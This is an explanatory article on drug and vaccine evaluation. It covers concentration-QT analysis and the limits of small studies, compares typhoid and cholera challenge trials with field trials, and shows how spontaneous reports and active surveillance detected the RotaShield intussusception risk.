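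The line can mislead when the mechanism is unknown. Macimorelin, a drug for diagnosing growth hormone deficiency, lengthened the QT interval only after its concentration had peaked. A model that explained the delay using only high-dose data would have predicted a smaller effect at lower doses. But an earlier study had tested two lower doses, and the QT interval followed the same course at both as at the high dose, so this drug's high-dose result was not a reliable guide to its effect at lower doses.

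### The validation study

*Implications of the IQ-CSRC Prospective Study* (Darpo, Garnett and colleagues, 2015) discusses a trial that tested whether small early studies could replace the thorough QT study. The trial involved 20 volunteers and six drugs. Five of the drugs were known to lengthen the QT interval, and the sixth, the antihistamine levocetirizine, was known not to. Nine volunteers received each drug, at a lower dose on the first day and a higher dose on the second, and six received a placebo.

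A drug counted as detected only if it had a significant slope and an upper confidence bound above 10 milliseconds at the peak concentration of the lower dose. For levocetirizine, the bound had to stay below 10 milliseconds at the higher dose.

| Drug | Predicted effect, milliseconds | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ondansetron | 9.7 | 6.2 to 12.8 |
| Quinine | 11.6 | 6.8 to 17.1 |
| Dolasetron | 7.4 | 3.0 to 11.0 |
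| Moxifloxacin | 14.5 | 10.5 to 17.7 |
| Dofetilide | 10.5 | 6.3 to 14.9 |
| Levocetirizine | 2.1 | −2.3 to 6.1 |

The study classified all six drugs correctly, but only five tested whether it could catch a drug that prolongs QT. Even if the method missed 45% of such drugs, it would have a 5% chance of catching all five. A small study can also easily meet the requirement for an upper bound above 10 ms, because its confidence intervals are wide.

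Simulations provide better evidence about the error rate. Researchers drew 25,000 small studies from the data of five thorough QT studies. When the small studies had at least nine people on the drug and six on placebo, they missed moxifloxacin's effect about 1% of the time in two datasets and 5% in a third. But for ketoconazole, whose peak effect is 7.6 milliseconds, the miss rate was 25% to 30%. Small studies are much less reliable near the threshold of concern. Darpo owned shares in iCardiac Technologies, the ECG company that funded the trial, although two of his three co-authors worked at the FDA.

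In December 2015, ICH accepted concentration-QT analysis as a basis for decisions. Thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the QT reports the FDA reviewed in 2016 to 41% in 2023, while early-trial substitutes rose from 6% to 39%.

### Missed exposure targets

Studies often fail to reach the concentrations they are supposed to cover. *Are Exposure Recommendations for QT Evaluation Being Fulfilled?* (Wakabayashi and Narukawa, 2025) examined 166 new drugs approved in Japan since 2015. Testing had not reached high clinical exposure for 28% of the 92 drugs with a conventional thorough QT study, and had not reached twice that level for half of the 22 drugs with a concentration-QT analysis.

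One reason is that a company usually runs its first human trials before it knows the final dose or the worst interaction, so it can learn years later that its "high" dose was too low. Wakabayashi and Narukawa recommend aiming for twice the therapeutic exposure in early trials to ensure that they reach high clinical exposure. For 38 of the thorough QT studies that the FDA reviewed, companies had asked to use early trial data instead. The FDA disagreed in 36 of those cases, most often because the drug concentrations were too low to justify omitting a positive control.

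A low concentration in the study is sometimes not a problem. Sepiapterin's absorption levels off, so doubling the dose less than doubled the concentration in the blood, but the same limit also keeps the concentration down in patients who take too much.

### QT prolongation and torsade in patients

A drug's average QT effect in volunteers isn't enough to determine how often it causes torsade in patients, and few drugs have a measured rate. Sotalol, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, does have one. *A systematic review on sex differences in adverse drug reactions* cites a study in which torsade occurred in 44 of 2,336 men who took it (1.9%) and 33 of 799 women (4.1%). Sotalol works partly by lengthening the QT interval, so a high rate is expected. But amiodarone, which belongs to the same class, causes less torsade than the other drugs in it, according to *QT Dispersion and Drug-Induced Torsade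 de Pointes* (Friedman, Miles and colleagues, 2021). One theory is that amiodarone delays recharging more evenly across the heart.

Andersson and colleagues compared the medicines of the Swedish torsade patients with those of all Swedes aged 65 or over. An odds ratio above 1 means the drug was more common among the torsade patients. The grades, from 0 to 3, come from a Swedish database for doctors that rates each drug's known risk of QT prolongation and torsade.

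| Drug | Main use | Risk grade | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotalol | Heart rhythm | 3 | 7.3 (3.3 to 19) |
| Amiodarone | Heart rhythm | 3 | 7.5 (2.2 to 39) |
| Citalopram | Depression | 2 | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.4) |
| Hydroxyzine | Anxiety, itching | 2 | 1.1 (0.6 to 1.9) |
| Ciprofloxacin | Infections | 2 | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) |
| Olanzapine | Psychosis | 1 | 6.6 (1.5 to 60) |
| Sertraline | Depression | 1 | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.8) |
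| Loperamide | Diarrhoea | 0 | 1.1 (0.5 to 2.2) |

The two drugs with the highest grade stand out, but among the lower-graded drugs, the grades hardly predict the odds ratios. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is crude. People who take sotalol or amiodarone already have heart trouble, which raises their risk regardless of the drug. Ciprofloxacin probably looks safer than it is, because patients take it for only a few days and the study counted only prescriptions from the 90 days before the torsade.

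US side-effect reports, which mostly reach the FDA because somebody suspected a drug, give different results. *Detection of Clinically Significant Drug-Drug Interactions in Fatal Torsades de Pointes* calculates how disproportionately often torsade appears in reports on each drug. The reporting odds ratio is 255 for sotalol, 58 for amiodarone, 53 for loperamide and 24 for citalopram. The gap between sotalol and amiodarone fits what Friedman and colleagues describe but doesn't appear in the Swedish data.

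Loperamide ranks near the top in the US reports but looks harmless in Sweden. Differences in exposure probably explain this, since some people take enormous doses as a substitute for opioids. A QT study based on recommended doses would not cover such misuse. Dose also seems to matter for citalopram. *Risk of out of hospital cardiac arrest in antidepressant drug users* (Eroglu, 2022) found a higher rate of cardiac arrest at doses above 20 milligrams, compared with sertraline.

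Many cases also involve several risk factors. Among the Swedish patients who took a drug with a known torsade risk, 30% also took another drug with a known or possible risk. Of all 762 patients, 44% had a diagnosed condition that raises the risk, such as heart failure. The thorough QT study measures one contribution to the risk, but the total also depends on who takes the drug and what else they take.

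### Does the test stop safe drugs?

Darpo and colleagues consider the thorough QT study overly sensitive. They think its cautious threshold and separate analysis of each time point have caused some drugs to be labeled QT prolongers without any demonstrated risk of torsade. Such a label can discourage doctors from prescribing a useful drug. Ji and colleagues at the FDA mention a related worry among scientists that, by focusing on the QT interval, companies abandon promising drugs, choose worse ones or overlook other harms.

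ICH's guideline already says that a positive study means a drug needs more investigation, not that it causes dangerous rhythms. Concentration-QT analysis addresses part of the criticism because it doesn't rely on the largest of many noisy estimates. But it keeps the 10-millisecond limit, so a drug with a real but harmless effect can still fail.

The 2022 guidance lets companies combine clinical data with laboratory evidence. If volunteers reach high clinical exposure but not twice that level, two negative laboratory results can replace the positive control. The first result comes from a test on cells with the hERG channel, through which potassium leaves heart cells as they recharge. Most drugs that lengthen the QT interval block this channel. Researchers find the drug concentration that blocks half the current and divide it by the concentration of free drug in patients at high clinical exposure.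 For the hypothetical drug with the itraconazole interaction, this safety margin is 30,000 / 288 = 104. The margin must exceed a threshold, 51 in this example, based on drugs known to cause torsade. The second result comes from an animal study that finds no QT prolongation at concentrations covering high clinical exposure.

The FDA accepted this combination for nirmatrelvir. Its QT study had only ten volunteers and reached 1.5 times the high clinical exposure, but monkeys showed no effect at twice that exposure. In the cell test, the highest concentration blocked only 12% of the current, so researchers had to extrapolate to estimate the safety margin, which they put between 173 and 2,726. The highest margin among the three reference drugs was 59, for dofetilide.

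This makes it cheaper to clear a drug that has no QT effect. If a drug does have one, the guidance allows optional tests of whether it also affects other currents in ways that might offset the danger. Companies can use the results to plan later trials. Some drugs, including many cancer treatments, are too toxic to give to healthy volunteers or at high doses. For these, a good clinical result normally supports only the weaker conclusion that an average effect of 20 milliseconds is unlikely. Laboratory evidence can in principle strengthen this to a finding of low risk, but no drug had received that finding by mid-2025.

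Ji and colleagues also point out that no drug has left the US market because of torsade since the guidelines took effect, although the review they cite dates from 2013. This is consistent with the test working, but companies have also become better at avoiding molecules that block hERG. Of the 424 QT reports that the FDA reviewed between 2016 and 2024, 70 involved drugs that lengthened the interval. These figures exclude molecules that companies dropped before any human trial, so we can't tell from them how many safe drugs were lost.

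## Vaccine challenge trials and field trials

A thorough QT study stops short of causing the dangerous heart rhythm. A challenge trial goes further and deliberately infects healthy volunteers under controlled conditions. Researchers vaccinate some of them, give the others a placebo or an unrelated vaccine, expose everyone to the disease, and count the cases in each group. The share of a group that becomes a case is its attack rate, and the two attack rates give the vaccine's efficacy:

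vaccine efficacy = 1 − (attack rate among the vaccinated / attack rate among the controls)

In a field trial, the participants go home after vaccination and the researchers wait to see who catches the disease. They calculate efficacy with the same formula, usually with cases per year of follow-up in place of attack rates. Several vaccines have gone through both kinds of trial, so their results in challenge trials can be compared with their results in ordinary life.

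### The Oxford typhoid trial

Typhoid fever is a bacterial infection that spreads through contaminated food and water and kills about 110,000 people a year. *Efficacy and immunogenicity of a Vi-tetanus toxoid conjugate vaccine* (Jin, Gibani and colleagues, 2017) tested a new vaccine that links a sugar from the bacterium's outer coat to a tetanus protein. The volunteers were healthy adults in Oxford who had never had typhoid or a typhoid vaccine.

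About a month after vaccination, each volunteer drank a bicarbonate solution to neutralize stomach acid, then 10,000 to 50,000 live typhoid bacteria. For two weeks they came in daily for a check-up and blood test. A volunteer counted as a case after 12 hours of fever at 38°C or more, or if typhoid bacteria appeared in the blood. Cases started antibiotics promptly, and everyone else took them on day 14.

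The dose was meant to infect 60% to 75% of unvaccinated people, which keeps the trial small. If 65% of them catch typhoid, about 30 people per group are enough to detect a vaccine that prevents 60% of cases. If only 10% catch it, the trial needs about 300 per group.

24 of 31 controls (77%) became cases, compared with 13 of 37 people who had the new vaccine (35%). The vaccine's efficacy was therefore 1 − 0.351 / 0.774 = 54.6%, with a 95% interval from 26.8% to 71.8%.

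### Three field trials

Field trials of the same vaccine in children gave much higher figures (Shakya, Voysey and colleagues, 2021, *Efficacy of typhoid conjugate vaccine in Nepal*; Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2024, *Efficacy of typhoid conjugate vaccine*; Qadri, Khanam and colleagues, 2021, *Protection by vaccination of children against typhoid fever*).

| Trial | Children vaccinated | Average follow-up | Yearly cases per 100,000, vaccinated | Yearly cases per 100,000, controls | Efficacy |
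|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 20,019 | 2 years | 72 | 342 | 79% (62% to 89%) |
| Malawi | 28,130 | 4.3 years | 40 | 183 | 78% (66% to 86%) |
| Bangladesh | 61,756 | 17 months | 96 | 635 | 85% (76% to 91%) |

(The children vaccinated include the controls, who received a different vaccine. The interval for Bangladesh is a 97.5% interval.)

If the vaccine's true efficacy were the same everywhere, chance would produce a gap this wide between Oxford and the pooled field results less than 1% of the time. Protection from vaccinated neighbours doesn't explain the gap either. The Bangladesh figure includes any such protection because whole neighbourhoods there received the same vaccine, but the Nepal and Malawi figures don't, because those trials assigned children individually. The timing should have favoured Oxford, where volunteers were exposed to the bacteria a month after vaccination. In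 Nepal, antibody levels fell by almost 90% between the first month and the eighteenth.

The risk of infection differed far more than the efficacy did. Over two weeks, the control group in Oxford had more than 200 times the risk that the control group in Nepal had over a year. Preventing one case took 2.4 vaccinations in Oxford and 163 among children in Malawi. A challenge trial can give a rough idea of the proportion of cases a vaccine prevents, but the number of cases prevented depends on how common the disease is, which only field data can show.

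### Was the dose too high?

Jin and colleagues think the large dose may have overwhelmed some volunteers' immunity. In challenge trials about 60 years earlier, vaccines known to work had failed against doses of a million bacteria or more.

A simple model gives an idea of how much the dose might matter. Suppose each bacterium has the same small chance of starting an infection, and the vaccine cuts that chance by a fixed proportion. If an average of m bacteria per person succeed, then

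attack rate = 1 − e^(−m)

The Oxford attack rates imply that m was 1.49 for the controls and 0.43 for the vaccinated, a reduction of 71%. Some of this benefit doesn't show up in the attack rate at a high dose, because a person whom three bacteria would have infected still becomes a case if the vaccine stops only two. Hardly anyone meets more than one successful bacterium at a low dose, so the efficacy would be the full 71%.

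On this model, the dose explains more than half of the gap between the Oxford trial and the field trials. But nobody knows how many bacteria people in Nepal or Malawi usually swallow, and the model may be wrong about how the vaccine works.

### What counts as a case

The Oxford researchers had to treat volunteers at the first sign of infection, so they chose a broad definition of typhoid. All 13 vaccinated volunteers counted as cases had bacteria in their blood, but at least seven never had a fever of 38°C. In Nepal, clinics took blood for culture only from children with at least two days of reported fever or a temperature of 38°C, so a child infected without symptoms would probably never have been counted as a case.

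The Oxford results can be recalculated with other definitions:

| What counts as a case | Controls (of 31) | Vaccinated (of 37) | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoid bacteria in stool | 22 | 22 | 16% |
| Fever of 37.5°C or more | 20 | 13 | 46% |
| The trial's own definition | 24 | 13 | 55% |
| Fever of 38°C or more | 17 | 6 | 70% |
| Fever of 38.5°C or more | 14 | 4 | 76% |
| Fever of 38°C or more, then bacteria in blood | 13 | 2 | 87% |

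The last definition is the closest to field practice. Jin and colleagues reported an efficacy of 87.1% under it, with an interval from 47.2% to 96.9%. The case numbers in that row follow from the published percentages. The vaccine seems to prevent illness better than it prevents infection.

This is good evidence that the definition matters, but the 87% figure is uncertain. Jin and colleagues chose the definition after seeing the data, and one more vaccinated case would have lowered the figure to 81%. Early treatment may also have inflated it. Among people who developed a fever, the fever began about three days later in the vaccinated group, so antibiotics had more time to prevent fevers in that group.

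Field trials may also miss mild infections because they take less blood. In Oxford, the typical case had 0.4 bacteria per millilitre of blood in the control group and 0.075 in the vaccinated group. The Bangladesh trial took 3 millilitres from each feverish child. At the Oxford concentrations, that sample would contain at least one bacterium 70% of the time for a control but only 20% of the time for a vaccinated person. A vaccine that prevented 55% of infections would then appear to prevent 87%. Children who have been feverish for days may carry more bacteria, so the small samples probably exaggerate the vaccine's efficacy by less than this.

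A definition can also be too loose. The Nepal trial gives four results for the same children:

| What counts as a case | Controls | Vaccinated | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive blood culture after at least three days of fever | 30 | 4 | 87% |
| Positive blood culture | 62 | 13 | 79% |
| Family reports a diagnosis of typhoid | 71 | 31 | 56% |
| Clinic suspects typhoid | 415 | 417 | −0.5% |

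Most children with suspected typhoid had another illness, which the vaccine could not prevent. The clinics confirmed typhoid in only 47 control children. If all of them were among the 415 suspected cases, 11% of those cases were typhoid, and an efficacy of 79% against typhoid would be an efficacy of about 9% against suspected typhoid. That is within the trial's interval of −15% to 12%.

Switching to a field definition doesn't always raise a challenge result by the same amount. The Oxford trial also tested an older vaccine made from the sugar alone. Its efficacy was 52% under both the trial's definition and the one closest to field practice, compared with about 69% in the first year of field trials.

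For the oral vaccine Ty21a, measured efficacy depended heavily on how a case was defined. *Using a Human Challenge Model of Infection to Measure Vaccine Efficacy* (Darton, Jones and colleagues, 2016) reports an efficacy of 35% under its main definition, 50% when counting everyone with a fever of 38°C, and 80% when counting only fever followed by bacteria in the blood. Jin and colleagues consider the 80% similar to field results, but a review that Patel and colleagues cite puts the vaccine's efficacy at 50% after about three years.

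### Age and earlier exposure

The Oxford volunteers were adults and the field participants were children. If the vaccine worked better at younger ages, efficacy should have been highest in the youngest children. In Malawi, it was lower in children under two (71%) than in older children (about 79%). In Bangladesh, it was 81% in children under two. None of the three field trials vaccinated adults, so efficacy could still differ between teenagers and adults.

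The antibody levels suggest there may be one. A month after vaccination, the average level was about 2,040 units in Nepal and 560 in Oxford, measured with the same commercial test. In the Oxford trial as a whole, people with higher levels were less likely to get typhoid, although this was not true within the group that had the new vaccine.

Earlier exposure to typhoid could have primed the Nepali children to respond more strongly. Shakya and colleagues found higher antibody levels before vaccination in older children, which fits this idea. But about a third of participants in Oxford had detectable antibodies before vaccination, and a slightly smaller share did in Nepal. Jin and colleagues attribute the Oxford antibodies to other bacteria with a similar coat. The antibody test may also miss other kinds of immunity from an earlier infection.

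The case definition and the dose are therefore the best-supported explanations, while the evidence for age and earlier exposure is weaker. The trials cannot show how much each factor contributed. A trial that gave different doses to similar groups of volunteers could isolate the effect of dose, but it would need many more people at low doses.

### A cholera vaccine that did worse in the field

For one cholera vaccine, the difference was in the opposite direction. Vaxchora is a single oral dose of live cholera bacteria altered so they cannot make working toxin. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Single-dose Live Oral Cholera Vaccine CVD 103-HgR Protects Against Human Experimental Infection*, gave 197 American adults either the vaccine or a placebo. Ten days or three months later, 134 drank about 100,000 cholera bacteria on a hospital ward, where staff weighed their stools and replaced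 the fluid they lost.

Chen and colleagues made the test harsher by recruiting extra people with blood group O, who tend to get more severe cholera. They counted anyone who passed at least three litres of diarrhoea as a case. There were cases in 39 of 66 people on placebo, 2 of 35 people exposed ten days after vaccination, and 4 of 33 exposed three months after vaccination. The vaccine's efficacy was therefore 90% at ten days and 80% at three months.

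Here too, the measured efficacy depended on the definition of illness. With mild cholera included, efficacy was 84.5% at ten days and 51% at three months. Protection against severe illness declined less.

Years earlier, the same vaccine strain had gone through a field trial in a poor part of Jakarta, Indonesia. *Efficacy trial of single-dose live oral cholera vaccine CVD 103-HgR* (Richie 2000) reports that 67,508 people aged 2 to 41 took the vaccine or a placebo and were followed for four years. There were 43 cholera cases in the vaccine group and 50 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 14%. The lower confidence bound was −24%, so the vaccine may have had no effect.

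One proposed reason is that oral vaccines produce weaker immune responses in poor communities. *Immunogenicity and efficacy of oral vaccines in developing countries* (Levine, 2010) lists several possible causes, including heavy worm infections and gut damage from constant contact with faecal bacteria. The dose that produced an antibody response in over 90% of North American adults did so in only 16% of Jakarta children aged five to nine.

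The Jakarta field trial had already raised the dose tenfold, and 64% to 70% of the vaccinated people tested had an antibody response. In the American trial, the vaccine was about 95% effective in people who responded. If it had protected responders in Jakarta equally well and nobody else, its efficacy there would have been about 63%, so weak responses explain only part of the fall to 14%.

Many people in Jakarta had also been exposed to cholera before. *Geographic disparities impacting oral vaccine performance* reports that 42% of those who started with high antibody levels responded to the vaccine, compared with 86% of those with low levels. But people who are already immune rarely catch cholera with or without the vaccine, so including them reduces the number of cases in both groups. This makes the efficacy estimate less precise but shouldn't lower it much.

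Another review, *Cholera*, suggests that so many people took the vaccine that cholera spread less, which would also have protected the placebo group. There were fewer cases than the researchers expected, though this could have had other causes.

The simplest explanation is that the vaccine works well at first and then wears off, in which case both results could be correct. The American trial measured protection only up to three months. The 14% mostly reflects later years, because only seven cases occurred in the first six months, too few to measure short-term protection.

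A result from the Micronesian island of Pohnpei fits this explanation. *Oral Cholera Vaccine Efficacy and Effectiveness* describes a mass vaccination there during an outbreak, using the same high dose as in Jakarta. The vaccine was 79% effective over three months. However, the researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people afterwards instead of assigning the vaccine at random, so those who took it may have differed in other ways. Cholera was also new to the island, so the effect of time can't be separated from that of earlier exposure.

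### Test and field results side by side

The table also includes the same review's results for a killed cholera vaccine. The challenge results use each trial's main definition.

| Vaccine | Efficacy in challenge trials | Results in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Typhoid conjugate | 55% | 78% to 85% |
| Typhoid, sugar alone | 52% | 69% in the first year |
| Typhoid, oral Ty21a | 35% | 50% after about three years |
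| Cholera, killed bacteria with part of the toxin | 64% | 62% in Bangladesh, 86% and 0% in Peru |
| Cholera, live CVD 103-HgR | 90% at ten days, 80% at three months | 14% over four years, 79% in an outbreak |

The challenge trials underestimated the efficacy of all three typhoid vaccines, as we would expect from a large dose and a broad definition of typhoid. The cholera challenge trials did not consistently err in either direction. Field results for the killed cholera vaccine also differ from one another by more than most challenge results differ from field results. The review treats the 0% result as an outlier and warns that even a randomized trial can mislead.

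Running challenge trials where the disease is common removes some of these differences. In Malawi, researchers gave adults a pneumococcal vaccine or a placebo and then put pneumococcus bacteria, a common cause of pneumonia, into their noses. These volunteers had been exposed to the bacteria all their lives, whereas the Oxford volunteers had not grown up exposed to typhoid. Fewer of the vaccinated volunteers became carriers. The researchers measured carriage because giving people pneumonia would be too dangerous, but protection against carriage may differ from protection against disease.

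### What regulators accept

The least demanding use of a challenge trial is to decide which vaccines should go on to a field trial. Darton and colleagues tested M01ZH09, an oral typhoid vaccine that had produced strong antibody responses in six earlier studies. After the challenge, 18 of 31 vaccinated volunteers were diagnosed with typhoid, compared with 20 of 30 on placebo, so the vaccine's efficacy was only 13%. A field trial might have taken years and thousands of participants to reach the same result.

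CVD 1902, an oral vaccine against the related disease paratyphoid fever, did better in a recent trial. The attack rate was 21% with the vaccine and 75% with placebo, an efficacy of just over 70%. The typhoid conjugate vaccine does not meet the need for a paratyphoid vaccine. In the Nepal trial, seven vaccinated children and six controls caught paratyphoid.

Challenge results can also support approval alongside other evidence. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended the typhoid conjugate vaccine in October 2017 and prequalified it that December, which allowed UN agencies to buy it. According to Qadri and colleagues, the evidence consisted of the Oxford trial and immune responses in places with typhoid. The Nepal trial had just started. The Gates Foundation helped fund the Oxford trial, and its perspective *A Global Agenda for Typhoid Control* cites the 87.1% efficacy in describing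 this evidence. Later field results were closer to that figure than to 54.6%, but WHO could not have known this in 2017.

When the FDA licensed Vaxchora for travellers, its challenge trial was the only direct evidence of efficacy. Chen and colleagues argue that no other trial was practical because travellers rarely catch cholera. If one in 100,000 unvaccinated travellers caught it (an invented figure), a trial with a million travellers in each group would produce only about ten cases among the controls.

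The FDA also accepted antibody responses as evidence that the result extended to people outside the challenge trial. In that trial, 2 of the 62 vaccinated people who had an antibody response developed moderate or severe cholera, compared with 4 of the 6 who had none. *Cholera Vaccine* (2022), recommendations from a US advisory committee, notes that no study had directly measured efficacy in people aged 2 to 17. More than 93% of those vaccinated at these ages had an antibody response, as did a similar share of adults. The approval now covers ages 2 to 64, but it remains unclear how useful the vaccine would be for people who live where cholera is common.

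Small challenge trials also cannot detect rare side effects. Only 95 people received Vaxchora in the efficacy trial, so its makers ran larger safety studies.

Field trials are still needed to learn how well a vaccine works in young children, whom researchers do not deliberately infect, and how long protection lasts. Patel and colleagues found that the typhoid vaccine's efficacy fell by only about 1.3 percentage points a year over four years in Malawi. But in Bangladesh, where follow-up was longer, estimated protection was about 50% three to five years after vaccination, with a wide interval from −13% to 78%. The decline was steepest in the youngest children, who may need a booster around the time they start school.

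## Drug side effects after approval: reports and rates

Larger safety studies catch some side effects that a small challenge trial would miss, but the rarest ones are usually found only after approval. By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has liver failure, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If one case occurs, it is hard to tell whether the drug caused it. Trials also tend to exclude people who have other illnesses or take other medicines, and many of these people will use the drug once it is on sale.

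Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of a medicine's harms after approval. Much of it relies on spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers tell a regulator about suspected side effects. The regulator can count these cases but doesn't know how many people took the drug. In active surveillance, researchers search the health records of a known population, such as an insurance plan's members, so they know both numbers. If people already suspect a particular rare harm, a company can also run a trial large enough to look for it before approval.

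### The proportional reporting ratio

The FDA has been receiving about six million reports a year, so analysts use simple statistics to decide which ones to investigate. A common choice is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how large a share of a drug's reports concern one side effect with the same share for all other drugs. Take an invented drug and liver failure:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | All reports |
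|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | 4,000 | 996,000 | 1,000,000 |

proportional reporting ratio = (40 / 2,000) / (4,000 / 1,000,000) = 2% / 0.4% = 5

Analysts often treat a ratio of 2 or more, with at least three cases, as a signal worth investigating. One advantage of the ratio is that uniform underreporting doesn't change it. If doctors report only a tenth of all side effects, whatever the drug, every number in the table shrinks by the same factor and the ratio stays at 5.

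But the ratio is not a rate, because the table doesn't include the number of patients who took the drug. Forty cases would be 1 in 500 among 20,000 patients and 1 in 100,000 among four million, but the ratio would be 5 either way. The ratio can also change while the risk stays the same. For example, it would fall to 2.5 if patients sent in another 2,000 reports of nausea. A drug that doubled the risk of every side effect would have a ratio of 1. The reporting odds ratios for torsade in the section on QT studies have the same limits.

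### The first rotavirus vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The FDA approved the first US vaccine against it, RotaShield, on August 31, 1998. The vaccine had a rare side effect called intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. Almost all children recover with prompt treatment, but some need surgery.

The trials had given a hint of the problem. Intussusception occurred in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 on placebo, a rate 2.3 times as high in the vaccinated group. However, the vaccinated group was also larger, so even with a harmless vaccine there would be a 39% chance of at least five of the six cases occurring in it. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), adds that these infants came from 27 trials of several candidate vaccines. Only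 about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield before approval. At the extra risk that CDC later estimated, one or two cases per 10,000 infants, that group would have had about one extra case.

The five cases pointed to a real risk partly by coincidence. All of them followed a second or third dose, whereas the later studies found most of the extra risk after the first dose and none after the third. The cases were still useful, because they prompted the manufacturer to list intussusception on the package insert and CDC's advisers to ask for monitoring.

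By July 7, 1999, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects spontaneous reports for CDC and the FDA, had received 15 reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination. In the previous eight years it had received four for all other vaccines combined, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose. If the vaccine played no role, the cases should have been spread more evenly over the weeks after vaccination, although doctors may also be more likely to report an illness that starts soon after a dose.

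### Observed and expected cases

Some infants will have an intussusception in the week after a vaccination by chance. To find out how many, CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) started from the background rate. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals had admitted 51 infants with the condition per 100,000 infant-years, where one infant-year is one infant followed for a year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and a week after each dose adds up to about 28,800 infant-years:

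expected cases = 28,800 × 51 / 100,000 ≈ 15

VAERS had 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June, fewer than chance alone would produce. But nobody knew what share of cases doctors had reported. CDC therefore also looked at the health insurer Kaiser Permanente in Northern California and at the state of Minnesota, where researchers had searched hospital records for every case. The infant-years and the VAERS rate below are calculated from CDC's figures.

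| Source | Infant-years in the week after a dose | Cases | Rate per 100,000 infant-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, before the vaccine | – | – | 51 |
| VAERS, whole country | 28,800 | 11 | 38 |
| Northern California Kaiser Permanente | 319 | 1 | 314 |
| Minnesota | 1,025 | 3 | 292 |

The two complete counts gave almost the same rate, about six times the background. These rates were based on only four cases, and at Kaiser the 95% interval for the age-adjusted relative risk ran from 0.7 to 50. CDC acknowledged that none of the evidence was conclusive, but on July 16, 1999, it recommended postponing the vaccinations, partly because the rotavirus season was still months away and waiting would do little harm.

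Larger studies soon confirmed the link. One compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not, across 19 states. CDC had begun that study in May, after only nine reports, according to *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*. Three to seven days after the first dose, the risk was 37 times as high as in unvaccinated infants (95% interval 13 to 110). A second study used the records of 463,277 children in managed care, 56,253 of them vaccinated, and found a 30-fold increase in risk.

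A 30-fold increase over a few days is a small absolute risk. At the New York rate, an infant has about a 1 in 143,000 chance of intussusception in any five-day period, and thirty times that is about 1 in 4,800. The two studies estimated the extra risk at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 11,000 vaccinated infants.

### Under-reporting and publicity

If the true rate in the week after a dose was about 300 per 100,000 infant-years, about 86 cases would have occurred in that week across the 1.5 million doses. VAERS had 11, or 13%. That percentage is rough because the rate is based on so few cases.

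*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) made a better estimate with a method called capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count wild animals. It matched VAERS reports against the cases that the two larger studies had found. VAERS held 47% of those cases, so it probably held about 47% of all cases. The method assumes that a case in one source is no more likely than other cases to appear in another, but publicity could easily make that false.

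The 47% must include late reports, because the 15 early ones were too few to make up such a share. News of the suspension prompted many more reports, and by the end of 1999 VAERS had 112 of infants who had fallen ill before mid-August. The number had grown more than sevenfold while doctors were giving hardly any vaccine, so anyone who read the monthly reports as a rate would have concluded that the danger rose sharply after vaccinations stopped.

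Intussusception is also unusually easy to report because it comes on suddenly, usually sends the child to hospital, and appeared in the package insert. For a side effect that develops slowly or resembles a common illness, the share of cases reported is probably much lower.

### The trials for the next vaccines

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and decided to test it for this one harm before approval. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) describe the trial's design in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. The trial would enrol at least 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo, and add groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000, if the result was still unclear. At a background rate of 50 cases per 100,000 infant-years and with 102 days of follow-up, 60,000 infants would produce only about eight cases.

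RotaTeq had to meet two conditions. During the trial, cases in the vaccinated group could not significantly outnumber those on placebo. An independent board kept a running count and could stop the trial as soon as they did. At the end, the upper 95% bound on the relative risk had to be 10 or less, which with eight cases meant that no more than four could be in the vaccinated group. A limit of 2 would have been too strict, because with eight cases even a harmless vaccine would have only about a 14% chance of meeting it.

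Heyse and colleagues tested these rules by simulating the trial. The simulated trial reached the stopping boundary 85% to 91% of the time when the vaccine had RotaShield's pattern of risk, and 6% of the time when it was harmless. In the actual trial, staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants.

GlaxoSmithKline ran a similar trial of its own vaccine, Rotarix. CDC gives both results:

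| Vaccine | Follow-up after each dose | Cases, vaccinated | Cases, placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaTeq | 42 days | 6 of 34,837 | 5 of 34,788 | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.4) |
| Rotarix | 30 days | 6 of 31,673 | 7 of 31,552 | 0.85 (0.30 to 2.42) |

(The relative risk for RotaTeq includes an adjustment for the repeated checks during the trial.)

The FDA approved RotaTeq in 2006 and Rotarix in 2008. Their trials were good evidence against a risk as large as RotaShield's, but they could not rule out a smaller one. Active surveillance through the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccination and medical records at several large US health plans, had covered about 77,000 first doses of RotaTeq by May 2008 and found no cases in the week after vaccination. CDC concluded that any extra risk in that week was no more than 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 50,000. The 3/n rule gives a limit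 close to the first figure.

Studies in several countries did find a small risk of between 1 and 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants, mostly in the week after a dose, according to a summary from the medical journal NEJM. At those rates, the 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in its trial would have had at most about two extra cases, too few to stand out from the handful expected by chance.

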